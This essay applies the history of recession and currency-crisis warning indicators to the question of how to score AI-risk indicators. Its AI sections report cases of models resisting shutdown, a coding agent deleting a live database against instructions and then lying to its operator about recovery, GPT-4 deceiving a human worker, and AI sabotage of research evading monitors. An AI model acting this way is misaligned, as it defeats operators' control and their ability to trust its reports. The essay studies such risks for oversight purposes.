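# Measuring the false-alarm and miss rates of warning indicators for AI risk

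## What a warning indicator is, and why economics has the longest record

A warning indicator is a measured quantity or observed sign that people expect to change before an event they want to foresee, as a barometer falls before a storm. In AI safety, the candidates include rising scores on tests of hacking skill and models that behave differently when they recognise a test. The events of concern range from serious cyberattacks to people losing control of an AI system. Any indicator can give a false alarm or miss an event that does occur, and for most of the AI candidates nobody has measured how often either happens. Economists have been checking recession indicators against later events since 1938, probably longer than anyone else who tries to foresee rare events in human affairs, and many of their mistakes are on the public record.

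### The recession signal of 2022

In late 2022 the US Leading Economic Index pointed to a recession. The index combines ten series, including factory hours, building permits and share prices, that tend to turn before the whole economy does. The Conference Board, a business research group in New York, publishes it every month. *Leading Economic Indicators and the Oncoming Recession* (Ozyildirim, 2022) reported the group's expectation that a recession would begin around the end of that year or early in the next. A few weeks later the Conference Board (2023) still read the index as a signal of recession within twelve months. By January 2024 the group had moved the expected contraction to the second and third quarters of 2024 (Conference Board, *LEI for the U.S. Inched Down in December*). On 20 February 2024 it said the index no longer signalled a recession, although the index had just fallen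 for the 23rd month in a row (Reuters, 2024).

The recession never came. The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private body whose dates for US recessions nearly everyone accepts, lists none after the pandemic slump of February to April 2020. US output grew at an annual rate of 4.2 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Business Cycle Indicators for October* (2026) on the economics blog Econbrowser.

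In this episode, the *indicator* is the index. The *target event* is the event an indicator is meant to warn of, defined so that outsiders can agree whether it happened; here it is a recession as dated by the NBER. The *threshold* is the value of the indicator at which someone declares an alarm. Under the rule in the Conference Board's *About the Leading Economic Index and the Coincident Economic Index* (2024), an alarm requires both that the index's six-month rate of change is below −4.4 percent and that most of its ten components are weakening. The second condition stopped being met in February 2024, when six of the ten components had made positive contributions over the previous six months.

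The *horizon* is the period after an alarm in which the event must occur for the alarm to count as correct. In the 2023 wording, it was twelve months. *Lead time* is the time between the first alarm and the event. The Conference Board puts the index's usual lead time at about seven months.

Without a horizon, the 2022 alarm could never have been proved wrong. The forecast date for the recession moved from early 2023 to the middle of 2024, and since another recession will presumably arrive some day, a defender of the alarm could have kept postponing the date. An alarm that came on in the summer of 2022 with a twelve-month horizon had failed by the summer of 2023.

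### The four-cell table

Counting errors takes a table with four cells. Suppose an official in a river town reads an upstream gauge every March and either declares a flood alarm for that spring or does not. After a hundred springs the town has this record:

| | Flood followed | No flood followed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 7 | 18 | 25 |
| No alarm | 3 | 72 | 75 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

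The alarm preceded seven of the ten floods, so the *hit rate* is 70 percent and the *miss rate* is 30 percent. It was also on in 18 of the 90 springs without a flood, so the *false-alarm rate* is 20 percent. *Precision* is the share of alarms that preceded a flood. In the top row, that is seven of 25, or 28 percent. With *a* hits, *b* false alarms, *c* misses and *d* springs with neither a flood nor an alarm, the hit rate is *a*/(*a*+*c*), the false-alarm rate is *b*/(*b*+*d*) and precision is *a*/(*a*+*b*).

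Writers use "false-alarm rate" for two different quantities. One is the share of quiet periods in which the alarm was on, which for this gauge is 18 out of 90, or 20 percent. The other is the share of alarms that were false, which is 18 out of 25, or 72 percent. Weather forecasters call the second quantity the false-alarm *ratio*, a term that is easy to misread. Fewer than three in ten of the gauge's alarms are real, but someone who hears that its false-alarm rate is 20 percent will probably suppose that four in five are. From here on, "false-alarm rate" means only the share of quiet periods with the alarm on, and the share of alarms that were false appears as one minus precision.

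Economists often report the share of alarms that were false. Under an old rule of thumb, three consecutive monthly falls in the leading index are a warning of recession. The Conference Board's 2001 *Business Cycle Indicators Handbook* lists thirteen such runs between 1959 and 2000 and classes four of them, or 31 percent, as false alarms (1966, 1978, 1987 and 1995). This percentage does not measure how often the alarm was on in months when no recession was approaching.

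Even with the same data, the 31 percent figure depends on definitions. Two of the nine runs that the Handbook does not class as false began in the month the economy peaked, too late to give warning. If they count as failures, the false share rises to 46 percent. The 1978 run, which is classed as false, began fourteen months before a recession. With an eighteen-month horizon it would count as a success, and if the two late runs still counted as successes too, the false share would fall to 23 percent.

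### From the 1938 list to the Sahm rule

Testing of recession indicators grew out of a request from the US Treasury. In 1937 the recovery from the Great Depression stopped, and Treasury Secretary Henry Morgenthau asked the NBER which statistics would best show when the new slump was ending. Wesley Mitchell, the NBER's director of research, and his colleague Arthur Burns answered in six weeks, according to Geoffrey Moore's *The Forty-second Anniversary of the Leading Indicators* (1983). They went through 487 monthly and quarterly series and kept 71 that had behaved fairly consistently around past recoveries. They usually required a series to have led, lagged or roughly coincided with the upturn in at least two-thirds of the cases on record.

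Their bulletin, *Statistical Indicators of Cyclical Revivals* (1938, reprinted 1961), covered recoveries only. Mitchell and Burns told readers not to treat the list as a "forecasting" machine and not to rely on one or two series, because every series they had found had been misleading at some point. The economy began to recover in June 1938, and the leading series on their list showed the first signs.

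In 1950 Moore drew up a new list of 21 series that also covered downturns, using records that ended in 1938. Nearly thirty years later he checked it against the six business cycles between 1948 and 1975. The series he had classed as leading did lead in 89 percent of comparisons at peaks, up from 80 percent in the older data, and in 71 percent at troughs, down from 81 percent. This is good evidence because the records he used to choose the list ended before these cycles began, but it is better evidence about misses than about false alarms. Moore reported that the leading series had skipped 6 percent of turning points in both periods, but he had no matching figure for false signals. He had not counted them in the 1950 study, and he found the term "not easy to define".

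Single series are erratic, so economists began to combine them. *Composite Indexes of Leading, Coinciding, and Lagging Indicators, 1948–67* (Shiskin and Moore, 1968) presented the composite form that the leading index still has. The US Commerce Department published the official version until 1995, when it chose the Conference Board to take over. Recessions differ in their causes, so an average of several good series tends to hold up better over time than any one of them, as *A More Timely and Useful Index of Leading Indicators* (McGuckin, Ozyildirim and Zarnowitz, 2003) argues. The components also have some economic logic, since employers cut hours before jobs and firms order machinery before they finish an investment.

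The yield curve is a simpler indicator that compares the interest rates on long-term and short-term government debt. Economists call it inverted when the long rate falls below the short one. Frankel (2025) explains in *How to forecast a recession* that an inversion reflects investors' belief that the central bank may cut rates because the economy may falter. *Monetary Policy, Inflation Outlook, and Recession Probabilities* (2022), an article in the Chicago Federal Reserve's journal, called it a powerful near-term predictor. In *Does the yield curve tell us a recession is coming soon?*, Smith (2024) counted one false positive, in 1966, among eight or nine inversions since the 1950s. That count left out the 2022 inversion, which Econbrowser's *The Term Spread and the Case of the Missing 2024 Recession* (2026) now scores as another false positive.

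The Sahm rule, devised by the economist Claudia Sahm, signals a recession when the three-month average of the unemployment rate rises at least half a percentage point above its low of the previous twelve months. Frankel points out that Sahm designed it to detect a recession already under way, so that a government could, for example, trigger stimulus payments quickly. Commentators often quote it as a forecast, but it would fail as an early warning because it provides no lead time.

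After the currency crises in Mexico in 1994 and East Asia in 1997, economists at the International Monetary Fund, central banks and universities built warning systems for currency and banking crises. These systems track monthly figures such as foreign reserves, exports and the exchange rate. They pool data from many countries, which covers more crises than one country's history could.

An indicator is also scored when it gives no signal. On 3 December 2026, none of four US recession gauges, including the yield curve and the Sahm rule, had crossed its threshold, according to EconoTimes' *US recession gauges show no signals as of Dec. 3* (2026). If a recession begins within the forecast horizon, the yield curve's lack of a signal will count as a miss.

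### How a recession gets its date

This scoring requires someone other than the forecaster to decide when a recession happened. In the United States, a committee of economists at the NBER has done so since 1978. The NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Procedure* defines a recession as a significant decline in activity that spreads across the economy and lasts more than a few months. The committee looks for the months when activity peaked and hit bottom, using measures such as employment, household income, consumer spending and industrial production, which it weighs without a formula.

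Newspapers often use a simpler test, two consecutive quarters of falling output, but the 2001 recession would not meet it. The committee also lets an extreme reading on one criterion make up for a weak one on another. It counted the two-month slump of 2020 as a recession because the slump was so deep and widespread.

The committee announces its dates late because it waits until it has no doubt about the turning point and the statistical agencies have made their standard revisions. For the six recessions since 1980, it announced the start 4 to 12 months afterwards and the end 8 to 21 months afterwards. The recessions that began in July 1990 and in 2020 were already over when the committee announced that they had begun, and it announced the start of the 2001 recession in that recession's final month. The benefit of waiting is that the committee has never had to change a date it has announced.

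Because of this delay, scoring an alarm can take far longer than the horizon. If the horizon is twelve months and the committee then takes up to another twelve to decide, scoring the alarm can take two years.

An outside arbiter doesn't remove every choice, either. In *The Term Spread As Recession Predictor, Post-2024* (2026), Menzie Chinn, an economist who writes for Econbrowser, credits a yield-curve model with catching every recession since 1960, but only after setting the pandemic aside as untypical. That seems reasonable, since bond traders in 2019 weren't pricing in a virus, but Chinn still chose which recessions to count after seeing the result.

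### What carries over to AI

Recessions recur often enough to expose a bad indicator, but too rarely to estimate a good one's error rates precisely. The NBER chronology contains 34 since 1857, twelve of them since 1948. Since January 1989, the compilers of the leading index have archived each month's figures as they stood at the time, and McGuckin and colleagues used 165 of these monthly snapshots to test what a forecaster could have known then. The Conference Board has also recorded failures, marking three of its own signals "False" on its chart of a stricter recession rule.

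AI has no committee that decides whether a system has escaped human control, or how much harm makes an incident a catastrophe. AI systems also change faster than economies do. Moore could test a 1950 list of indicators on data from the 1970s because factories still cut hours before they cut staff. Developers replace a leading AI model within months, and an indicator that worked on one model may not work on its successor.

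The biggest gap is in the table's left-hand column. Hits and misses are both zero for the gravest events that people fear from AI, such as a lasting loss of human control or an AI-assisted attack with mass casualties, because none has happened. The hit rate and the miss rate are therefore undefined (zero divided by zero), and precision is zero for every indicator that has ever sounded, however good it is. Only the false-alarm rate still differs between indicators, and an indicator that never sounds would score best on it. Lesser AI incidents do recur and can fill all four cells, but anyone who tests an indicator on them still has to argue that it would also work for the graver events.

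## The AI warning indicators proposed so far, and how to make them testable

Most proposed AI warning signs measure one of four things: what models can do, how much AI research is automated, how models behave, or what has already gone wrong. To fill in a four-cell table for any of them, we need a target event, a time horizon and a threshold. None of the proposals below supplies all three, but questions on forecasting sites usually do, because someone has to settle them by a set date.

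### Capability

*Canaries in Technology Mines* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2020) describes a method for finding early signs of a transformative advance in AI. Researchers ask experts what AI still cannot do, then draw a causal map in which an arrow from one ability to another means that progress on the first makes progress on the second more likely. The abilities with the most outgoing arrows are the "canaries", since progress on them should lead to progress on many others.

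Cremer and Whittlestone tried out the method by interviewing 25 experts, in fields from machine learning to animal cognition, and turning their answers into 34 milestones. Their map yielded two canaries, symbol-like representation (the ability to form abstract, discrete concepts and recombine them) and flexible memory (the ability to store, recognise and reuse knowledge).

The target event was "high-level machine intelligence", meaning AI that performs like an average adult on the mental tasks that matter for economically relevant work. Cremer and Whittlestone gave no horizon and no test for whether a model had either ability. On their map, symbol-like representation leads to grammar and mathematical reasoning, and models have since acquired both. That might be a success for the canary, but nobody can check, because the 2020 proposal didn't define what would count as having symbol-like representation.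 Cremer and Whittlestone also drew the map without the experts and presented it as one of many possible maps. A later version, *Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021), added a second illustration, on harm from language models. The method is a reasoned way to pick candidate indicators, as Mitchell and Burns did in 1938, but they could check theirs against past recoveries.

AI developers now have capability thresholds of their own. After a 2024 summit in Seoul, twelve companies published safety frameworks that describe the abilities they consider dangerous and what they will do when a model has them. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI works out how severe harm could arise in areas such as cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, then sets thresholds for the abilities involved. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines the two levels in the 2025 revision. "High"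 capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" capability could open unprecedented ones. High capability triggers safeguards. OpenAI had not yet specified its response to Critical capability, according to the forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached the upper threshold, Critical. It helps that the alarm has an exact date, a known decision-maker and a threshold set in advance. But it has no time horizon, and it is unclear what would prove it wrong. "Cannot rule out" is true whether or not Astra has the ability, and the definition of Critical refers to harm that *could* follow. If a year passes without a severe attack, the alarm may have been false or the safeguards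 may have worked. A checkable version might be that within six months outside testers will see Astra break into a well-defended network without human help.

Developers' thresholds are mainly rules for their own conduct. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes the ideal as an if-then pair, in which a measure of safeguards must reach one threshold when a measure of risk reaches another. An auditor can check whether a company kept such a rule without knowing whether the danger was real.

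Many of the rules are too loose even for that. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, Cohere scored lowest at 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept, and thresholds often used words like "severe" without a measurable definition. It was often unclear who had the final say. Several companies measured risk relative to their competitors, so their thresholds could move when a rival released something dangerous. These scores apply to the 2025 versions of the frameworks. Some companies had already weakened earlier commitments by then, so a tester has to record which version was in force on the day of an alarm.

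Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) warn against treating indicators as fixed thresholds, or "trip wires". Their study from the research organisation RAND, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, lists five things to watch, including novel reasoning, spending on computing power and abilities that bear on national security. They point out that AI has already passed professional examinations and other milestones that once seemed remarkable, without any dramatic change in policy, and that people dispute what a threshold means even as AI crosses it.

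This is a good argument against automatic responses, but I see no reason it should rule out scoring.

A government can write down what it will count as an alarm without deciding how it will respond, and still check later whether the alarm was correct. Sarma and colleagues suggest rethinking plans when AI completes multiweek software projects on its own, or when more than 50 percent of AI research is automated. Both triggers still need definitions. For example, half of AI research could mean half of the tasks, working hours or spending.

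### Automation of AI research

If AI systems did most of the work of improving AI, progress might speed up sharply while people understood less and less of it. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, held a workshop on this possibility in July 2025. In their account of it, Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, list fourteen indicators in three groups:

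- three broad abilities: finishing long tasks, handling messy ones and learning on the fly
- four kinds of benchmark, for engineering, experiments, ideas and research strategy
- seven signs from inside AI companies, such as hiring patterns and the gap between the models a company uses itself and those it has released

Toner and colleagues expect that the abilities and benchmarks may give advance notice, while the company signs may lag events. For example, a company could sideline its researchers well before its hiring figures changed. They rate three indicators as especially feasible and valuable: the length of tasks that AI can complete, the measured pace of research progress, and the impressions of researchers at AI companies.

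They give no thresholds or horizons. Participants worried most about an "intelligence explosion", in which AI-driven improvements compound and capabilities grow extremely fast. Participants thought it possible but disagreed about how likely it was, and Toner and colleagues doubt that new data would settle the disagreement. For example, if AI took over most coding at a leading company, people who expect an explosion would see the start of one, while people who expect a plateau would say that coding was the easy part because it is unusually simple to specify and check.

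The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable an observation is if the event is coming than if it is not. If automated coding is about equally probable either way, its likelihood ratio is close to one and it should hardly change anyone's mind. A useful indicator must measure something on which the two camps expect different results. The hardest research tasks, such as setting a research strategy, might qualify, but Toner and colleagues warn that data on them may become available only shortly before full automation. They suggest watching how fast AI progresses from easier tasks to harder ones instead.

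*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, March 2026) proposes another fourteen measures. They range from experiments and staff surveys to company records, such as the share of research spending that goes to computing. Many bear on what the paper calls the oversight gap, the difference between the oversight AI research needs and the oversight it gets. The gap is a quantity that can widen or narrow, so a tester would still have to choose a target event.

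Chan and colleagues say which changes would be worrying but not how large they would have to be. For example, they write that it "could raise significant concerns" if companies use AI more in high-stakes decisions while defects in AI-written work increase. For some measures, even the direction of change is uncertain. The number of human researchers might fall as AI replaces them, or it might hold steady or rise until just before full automation, because people would still be doing the work that AI could not. In the second case, an alarm set to go off when headcount falls could give no warning until automation was almost complete.

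### Behaviour

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, published a warning scheme for loss of control in February 2026. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, define loss of control as a state in which an AI system has strayed so far from its authorised limits that its operators can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse the unwanted results. They took their method from intelligence analysts, who during the Cold War listed the steps an enemy would take before an attack and then watched for them. Their list has seven indicators:

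- scheming: covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend while appearing to comply
- manipulation: finding and exploiting vulnerable people or weak oversight
- deception: systematically creating false beliefs in people
- self-preservation: avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement
- unauthorised resource acquisition: obtaining access, permissions or human help beyond what operators allow
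- goal misgeneralisation: competently pursuing the wrong goal in situations unlike training
- model and behaviour drift: gradually losing safe behaviour over time in use

According to the paper, all seven indicators have already appeared. It describes eleven groups of cases, most of them from experiments. In one experiment, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 trials. In a 2025 case from real use, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live database despite repeated instructions to change nothing. It then created more than 4,000 fake user records and wrongly told its operator that the data could not be restored.

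The evidence for these indicators is uneven. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues label each group of cases with the indicators it shows, but they label no group with unauthorised resource acquisition. One of their cases seems to fit that indicator, a test in which GPT-4 got a human worker to solve a "prove you are not a robot" puzzle by claiming to have poor eyesight. Under goal misgeneralisation, they include a study that found security flaws in about 12 percent of some 7,700 AI-generated code files. If the definition is that broad, the indicator will be present for as long as AI writes imperfect code.

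A sign that is always on cannot separate dangerous periods from safe ones. Suppose the river town in the flood example raised a red flag every spring. The flag would precede all ten floods, for a hit rate of 100 percent, and it would also fly in all 90 springs without a flood, for a false-alarm rate of 100 percent. Its precision would be 10 percent, the same as the share of springs with floods. The likelihood ratio of an alarm is the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate, provided both count the same periods, and here it would be one.

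Tkeshelashvili and colleagues argue that even a 5 percent probability of the worst case should make loss of control a priority. A warning sign that is equally likely whether or not loss of control is coming has a likelihood ratio of one, and seeing it would leave that probability at 5 percent. A sign four times as likely when loss of control is coming as when it isn't would raise the probability to about 17 percent (odds of 1 to 19 become 4 to 19).

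The cases are still useful. They were partly meant to persuade policymakers that loss of control is more than science fiction, and a single well-documented case can help do that. The first appearance of a behaviour is also informative, but it happens only once. To warn repeatedly, an indicator needs a value that can rise and fall, such as the share of trials in which a model resists shutdown. That share also depends on the test's instructions. Some models resisted less often when researchers told them more clearly that shutdown took priority.

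### Incidents

The IST scheme also has six warning levels, based on how often the behaviours occur and how serious they are. "Production" here means ordinary use, not research or testing.

| Level | Main conditions |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No signs in research, testing or production |
| 1, low | Signs only in research or controlled tests |
| 2, medium | Isolated production incidents, or several research findings on the same indicator |
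| 3, high | Multiple production incidents with consistent patterns; two or more indicators in one system; signs growing more frequent or sophisticated |
| 4, severe | Widespread production incidents; three or more indicators in one case; strategic concealment; measurable harm |
| 5, emergency | Control mechanisms fail, corrections do not work and harm occurs at scale |

The levels partly solve the problem, since the world can be at Level 2 in one year and Level 3 in another. But Tkeshelashvili and colleagues do not define "multiple" or "widespread", or make clear whether a level requires all its conditions or only one.

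The Replit case shows that the rating depends on whether Level 4 requires any one of its conditions or all of them. The paper identifies three indicators in the case (deception, self-preservation and scheming), the agent concealed what it had done, and the loss of a live database is measurable harm. If any one condition is enough, the world reached Level 4 in 2025. If all are required, readers must judge whether production incidents were widespread, and a cautious reader could stop at Level 2. The paper does not give a current level.

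The scale also has no rule for lowering the level. "Multiple incidents" has no time limit, so a running total can only grow, and after enough years the level would be stuck at the top of its range, like the seven signs themselves. Level 5 describes loss of control itself, so only the lower levels can warn of it. They may give little notice, since the authors caution that by Level 4 the systems may already be in use on a large scale.

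Another weakness of incident counts is that they depend on how hard people look. Chan and colleagues propose counting how often AI systems try to subvert a company's research, for example by sabotaging experiments. They note that some attempts will go undetected and that some apparent attempts may turn out to be misunderstood instructions. Another of their measures, the share of planted sabotage attempts that a company's monitoring catches, could help with the problem of undetected attempts.

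If the monitoring catches 60 percent of planted attempts and finds 12 real ones, the true number of real attempts is probably around 20. If the company improves its monitoring to 90 percent and finds 18 the next quarter, the estimate is still 20, although the raw count has risen by half. The correction assumes that real attempts are as easy to catch as planted ones, which may well be wrong for a model that conceals its attempts.

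### One warning level as a testable claim

The first condition of Level 3, multiple production incidents with consistent patterns across different deployments, can be restated as a falsifiable claim. The numbers in the right-hand column are illustrative.

| Part | IST's Level 3 | Testable version |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Loss of control, in general terms | An AI system in commercial use continues a forbidden action for at least an hour after its operators try to stop it, and causes at least $1 million of damage |
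| Horizon | None | The four quarters after the alarm |
| Threshold | "Multiple" incidents, "consistent patterns" | At least five incidents in one quarter in which AI systems deceived their operators, at three or more companies |
| Data source | None specified | The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, as it stood 30 days after the quarter ended |
| Who decides | Not stated | A named person with no ties to IST or any AI developer, who rules within 60 days and publishes the reasons |

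The claim is that the event follows alarm quarters more often than it follows other quarters. If it does not, the indicator has failed.

The target event is much milder than Level 5, because a test needs an event that might happen more than once. It also has to differ from the incidents that set off the alarm. The Replit case would count towards the threshold but would not be a target event, because the agent did not carry on for an hour while people tried to stop it. If the target event were "any destructive act against instructions", the Replit case would count as both a warning and the event it warned of.

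A made-up record shows which choices change the result. Over twelve quarters, the database gains 1, 2, 5, 2, 3, 4, 3, 3, 6, 4, 7 and 5 qualifying incidents, always at three or more companies. One target event causes $2 million of damage in the sixth quarter, and another causes $40 million in the eleventh. No target event occurs in the year after the record ends. Each row after the first changes one choice.

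| Rule | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| As written | 2 of 2 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Threshold of three incidents | 2 of 2 | 3 of 4 | 6 of 9 |
| Horizon of two quarters | 1 of 2 | 3 of 8 | 1 of 4 |
| Damage of at least $10 million | 1 of 1 | 3 of 8 | 1 of 4 |
| Stricter judge, who rejects one incident each quarter | 1 of 2 | 1 of 4 | 1 of 2 |
| Threshold that rises with AI use, which doubles after the tenth quarter | 2 of 2 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

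Shortening the horizon changes the third-quarter alarm from a success to a false alarm, because the event came three quarters later. Raising the damage requirement has the same effect, because the event no longer counts. The stricter judge might attribute one incident per quarter to malfunction rather than deception, in which case there is no third-quarter alarm and the indicator misses the first event.

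Adjusting for use makes the indicator look perfect. The adjustment is reasonable because twice as many AI agents will produce more incidents even if each is as safe as before. But someone who thought of it only after seeing the two false alarms at the end would have no evidence that it works. Precision on the same twelve quarters ranges from 25 to 100 percent depending on the row, so the tester has to publish one row, with the judge's name, before the first quarter begins.

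## Counting errors and choosing a threshold

A tester who has to fix a threshold in advance needs a rule for choosing it, and economists who study currency crises have tried several. The best-known rule is to choose the threshold that gives the fewest false alarms relative to hits. That threshold can be so strict that the alarm stays off before most crises.

### The signals method

Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart (1997), in *Leading indicators of currency crises*, proposed a warning system in which each indicator has its own alarm. Their target event is a month in which a currency falls sharply, the central bank loses much of its foreign reserves, or both. They averaged the two monthly changes, with weights that made them equally variable, and declared a crisis when the average was more than three standard deviations above its mean for that country. Because the average includes reserve losses,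 an attack on a currency can count as a crisis even if the central bank fights it off. Kaminsky (2000), in *Currency and Banking Crises*, counts 76 crises in the sample of 20 countries from 1970 to 1995.

They then chose 15 indicators that economic theory connects with crises and that had monthly figures available. These include exports, foreign reserves, share prices and the real exchange rate, which is the price of a country's goods relative to foreign goods. The horizon is 24 months, which Edison (2000), in *Do Indicators of Financial Crises Work?*, calls somewhat arbitrary but consistent with other studies.

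Each threshold is a percentile of a country's own history. If the threshold for reserves is set at the worst 10 percent of months, the alarm is on for 10 percent of months in every country. In Edison's data, that threshold was a yearly loss of about 9 percent of reserves in Thailand, 22 percent in Korea and almost 50 percent in Mexico. The method adjusts for differences in volatility between economies. But Bespalova (2015) points out in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly… signals of currency crises* that it also gives every country the same share of alarms, however many crises it has. If a regulator set thresholds for AI incidents this way, company by company, the most careful developer would set off as many alarms as the most reckless one.

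Kaminsky and colleagues chose the percentile that minimised the *noise-to-signal ratio*, which is the false-alarm rate divided by the hit rate, or the inverse of the alarm's likelihood ratio. At a noise-to-signal ratio of 0.2, the alarm is five times as likely to be on in a month before a crisis as in a quiet month. At a ratio of one, the alarm carries no information.

Edison reprints the original results, and the table shows some of the best and worst, with precision counted in months.

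| Indicator | Noise-to-signal ratio | Crises with at least one signal | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real exchange rate, compared with its trend | 0.19 | 57% | 67% |
| Exports | 0.42 | 85% | 49% |
| Share prices | 0.47 | 64% | 49% |
| Money supply relative to foreign reserves | 0.48 | 80% | 46% |
| Real interest rate | 0.77 | 89% | 34% |
| Imports | 1.16 | 54% | 26% |
| Bank deposits | 1.20 | 49% | 25% |
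| Lending rate relative to deposit rate | 1.69 | 67% | 18% |

In a similar sample of 25 countries, Reinhart, Goldstein and Kaminsky (2000), in *Early Warning System*, put the chance of a crisis within the horizon at 27 to 29 percent for any month, with or without a signal. By that standard, a crisis was less likely than average when the lending rate gave a signal. The real exchange rate still ranked first in the larger sample, with a ratio of 0.22, and the lending rate and bank deposits tied for last at 1.32.

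Other economists had trouble reproducing the original figures. *Are Currency Crises Predictable?* (Berg and Pattillo, 1999) used the same 20 countries and years, but four of the 12 indicators that had scored below one now scored above it. Share prices went from third best, at 0.47, to second worst, at 1.81. Berg and Pattillo could not match 14 of the 76 crisis dates and found that seemingly small data revisions could change the results a great deal.

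### Why the lowest ratio can be a bad choice

The real exchange rate has by far the best ratio, but its alarm missed about three-quarters of pre-crisis months. The alarm was set to sound in the most extreme 10 percent of months. Its precision was 67 percent, and crises followed about 28 percent of all months, so the alarm must have been on in roughly 24 percent of pre-crisis months and 5 percent of quiet ones.

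The threshold itself limits the hit rate. Edison gives the example of a country with four crises in 300 months. The two years before each crisis add up to 96 months, but a threshold that flags 10 percent of months allows only 30 alarms. Even if every alarm were correct, the hit rate would be only about 31 percent.

A stricter threshold reduces both hits and false alarms. The noise-to-signal ratio improves whenever false alarms fall by a larger proportion than hits, no matter how many hits are lost. An alarm that sounds only once in a century, and correctly, has the best possible ratio, zero.

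This happens with real data too. Kaminsky combined the separate indicators into one index, gave more weight to those with lower ratios, and converted the index into a probability of crisis. Berg and Pattillo re-estimated it for 23 countries from 1970 to April 1995. With a cutoff of 50 percent, the hit rate was 9 percent and the false-alarm rate 1.6 percent, a ratio of 0.17. With a cutoff of 25 percent, the rates were 41 and 15 percent, a ratio of 0.37. Minimising the ratio would mean choosing the 50 percent cutoff, which missed 91 percent of pre-crisis months.

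Kaminsky and colleagues limited the problem by searching only thresholds that flagged the most extreme 10 to 20 percent of months. When Edison repeated the search, nine of 14 indicators ended up at the 10 percent limit. A wider search would probably have produced even stricter thresholds.

### The curve and the area under it

Instead of judging an indicator at one threshold, a tester can plot its hit rate against its false-alarm rate at every threshold. Statisticians call the result a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, a name that comes from radar. Suppose the official in the river town had been sounding the alarm at gauge readings above three metres. Over the same hundred springs, other thresholds would have given these results:

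| Alarm above | Floods caught | False alarms | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Noise-to-signal ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 metres | 4 of 10 | 3 of 90 | 40% | 3% | 0.08 |
| 3 metres | 7 of 10 | 18 of 90 | 70% | 20% | 0.29 |
| 2 metres | 9 of 10 | 45 of 90 | 90% | 50% | 0.56 |

The curve plots the hit rate on the vertical axis against the false-alarm rate on the horizontal axis. It starts at the bottom left, where the alarm never sounds, rises through the three points, and ends at the top right, where the alarm is always on. A perfect indicator's curve would go straight up the left side and then along the top. An alarm that sounds at random has equal hit and false-alarm rates, so its curve is the diagonal.

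The area under the curve sums this up in one number. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen flood spring had a higher gauge reading than a randomly chosen quiet spring, with ties counting as half. A perfect indicator has an area of 1, and one that ranks springs no better than a coin toss has an area of 0.5. Joining the gauge's points with straight lines gives an area of about 0.81.

The plot also shows why minimizing the noise-to-signal ratio leads to strict thresholds. The lower the ratio, the steeper the line from the bottom-left corner to the point on the curve. On most curves, this line is steepest for points near that corner, where the alarm hardly ever sounds.

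Candelon, Dumitrescu and Hurlin (2010), in *How to evaluate an early warning system?*, took the area under the ROC curve and several related measures from credit scoring, where lenders use them to measure how well a score separates good borrowers from bad. They objected to ranking warning systems by the noise-to-signal ratio because a lower threshold catches more crises but also gives more false alarms, and the ratio alone doesn't show whether that trade-off is worthwhile. The area doesn't show this either. It covers every threshold, including ones nobody would use, so two indicators with the same area can differ greatly in the range that matters. It is most useful for comparing indicators before anyone has decided how bad each kind of error is.

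### Putting a price on each error

Alessi and Detken (2009), in *'Real Time' Early Warning Indicators for Costly Asset Price Boom/Bust Cycles*, made that decision explicit. They defined the policymaker's loss as

*L* = θ × miss rate + (1 − θ) × false-alarm rate,

where θ (theta) is a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how much the policymaker minds misses compared with false alarms. A policymaker with a θ of 0.8 gives the miss rate four times the weight of the false-alarm rate.

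A policymaker can also ignore the indicator. Never sounding an alarm gives a miss rate of 1 and a loss of θ, and always sounding one gives a loss of 1 − θ. Alessi and Detken define an indicator's *usefulness* as the smaller of these two losses minus the indicator's own loss, or min(θ, 1 − θ) − *L*. If usefulness is negative, the policymaker would do better without the indicator.

For the river gauge, the losses are:

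| Rule | θ = 0.2 | θ = 0.5 | θ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never sound the alarm | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Above 4 metres | **0.15** | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| Above 3 metres | 0.22 | **0.25** | 0.28 |
| Above 2 metres | 0.42 | 0.30 | **0.18** |
| Always sound the alarm | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

The best threshold falls from four metres to two as θ rises. At three metres and a θ of 0.5, the loss is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.25, and the usefulness is 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25. The best usefulness is only about 0.05 at a θ of 0.2, and 0.02 at 0.8. Someone who cares mainly about one kind of error can nearly eliminate it by never or always sounding the alarm, so an imperfect gauge adds little. Above a θ of about 0.83, a permanent alarm beats all three thresholds.

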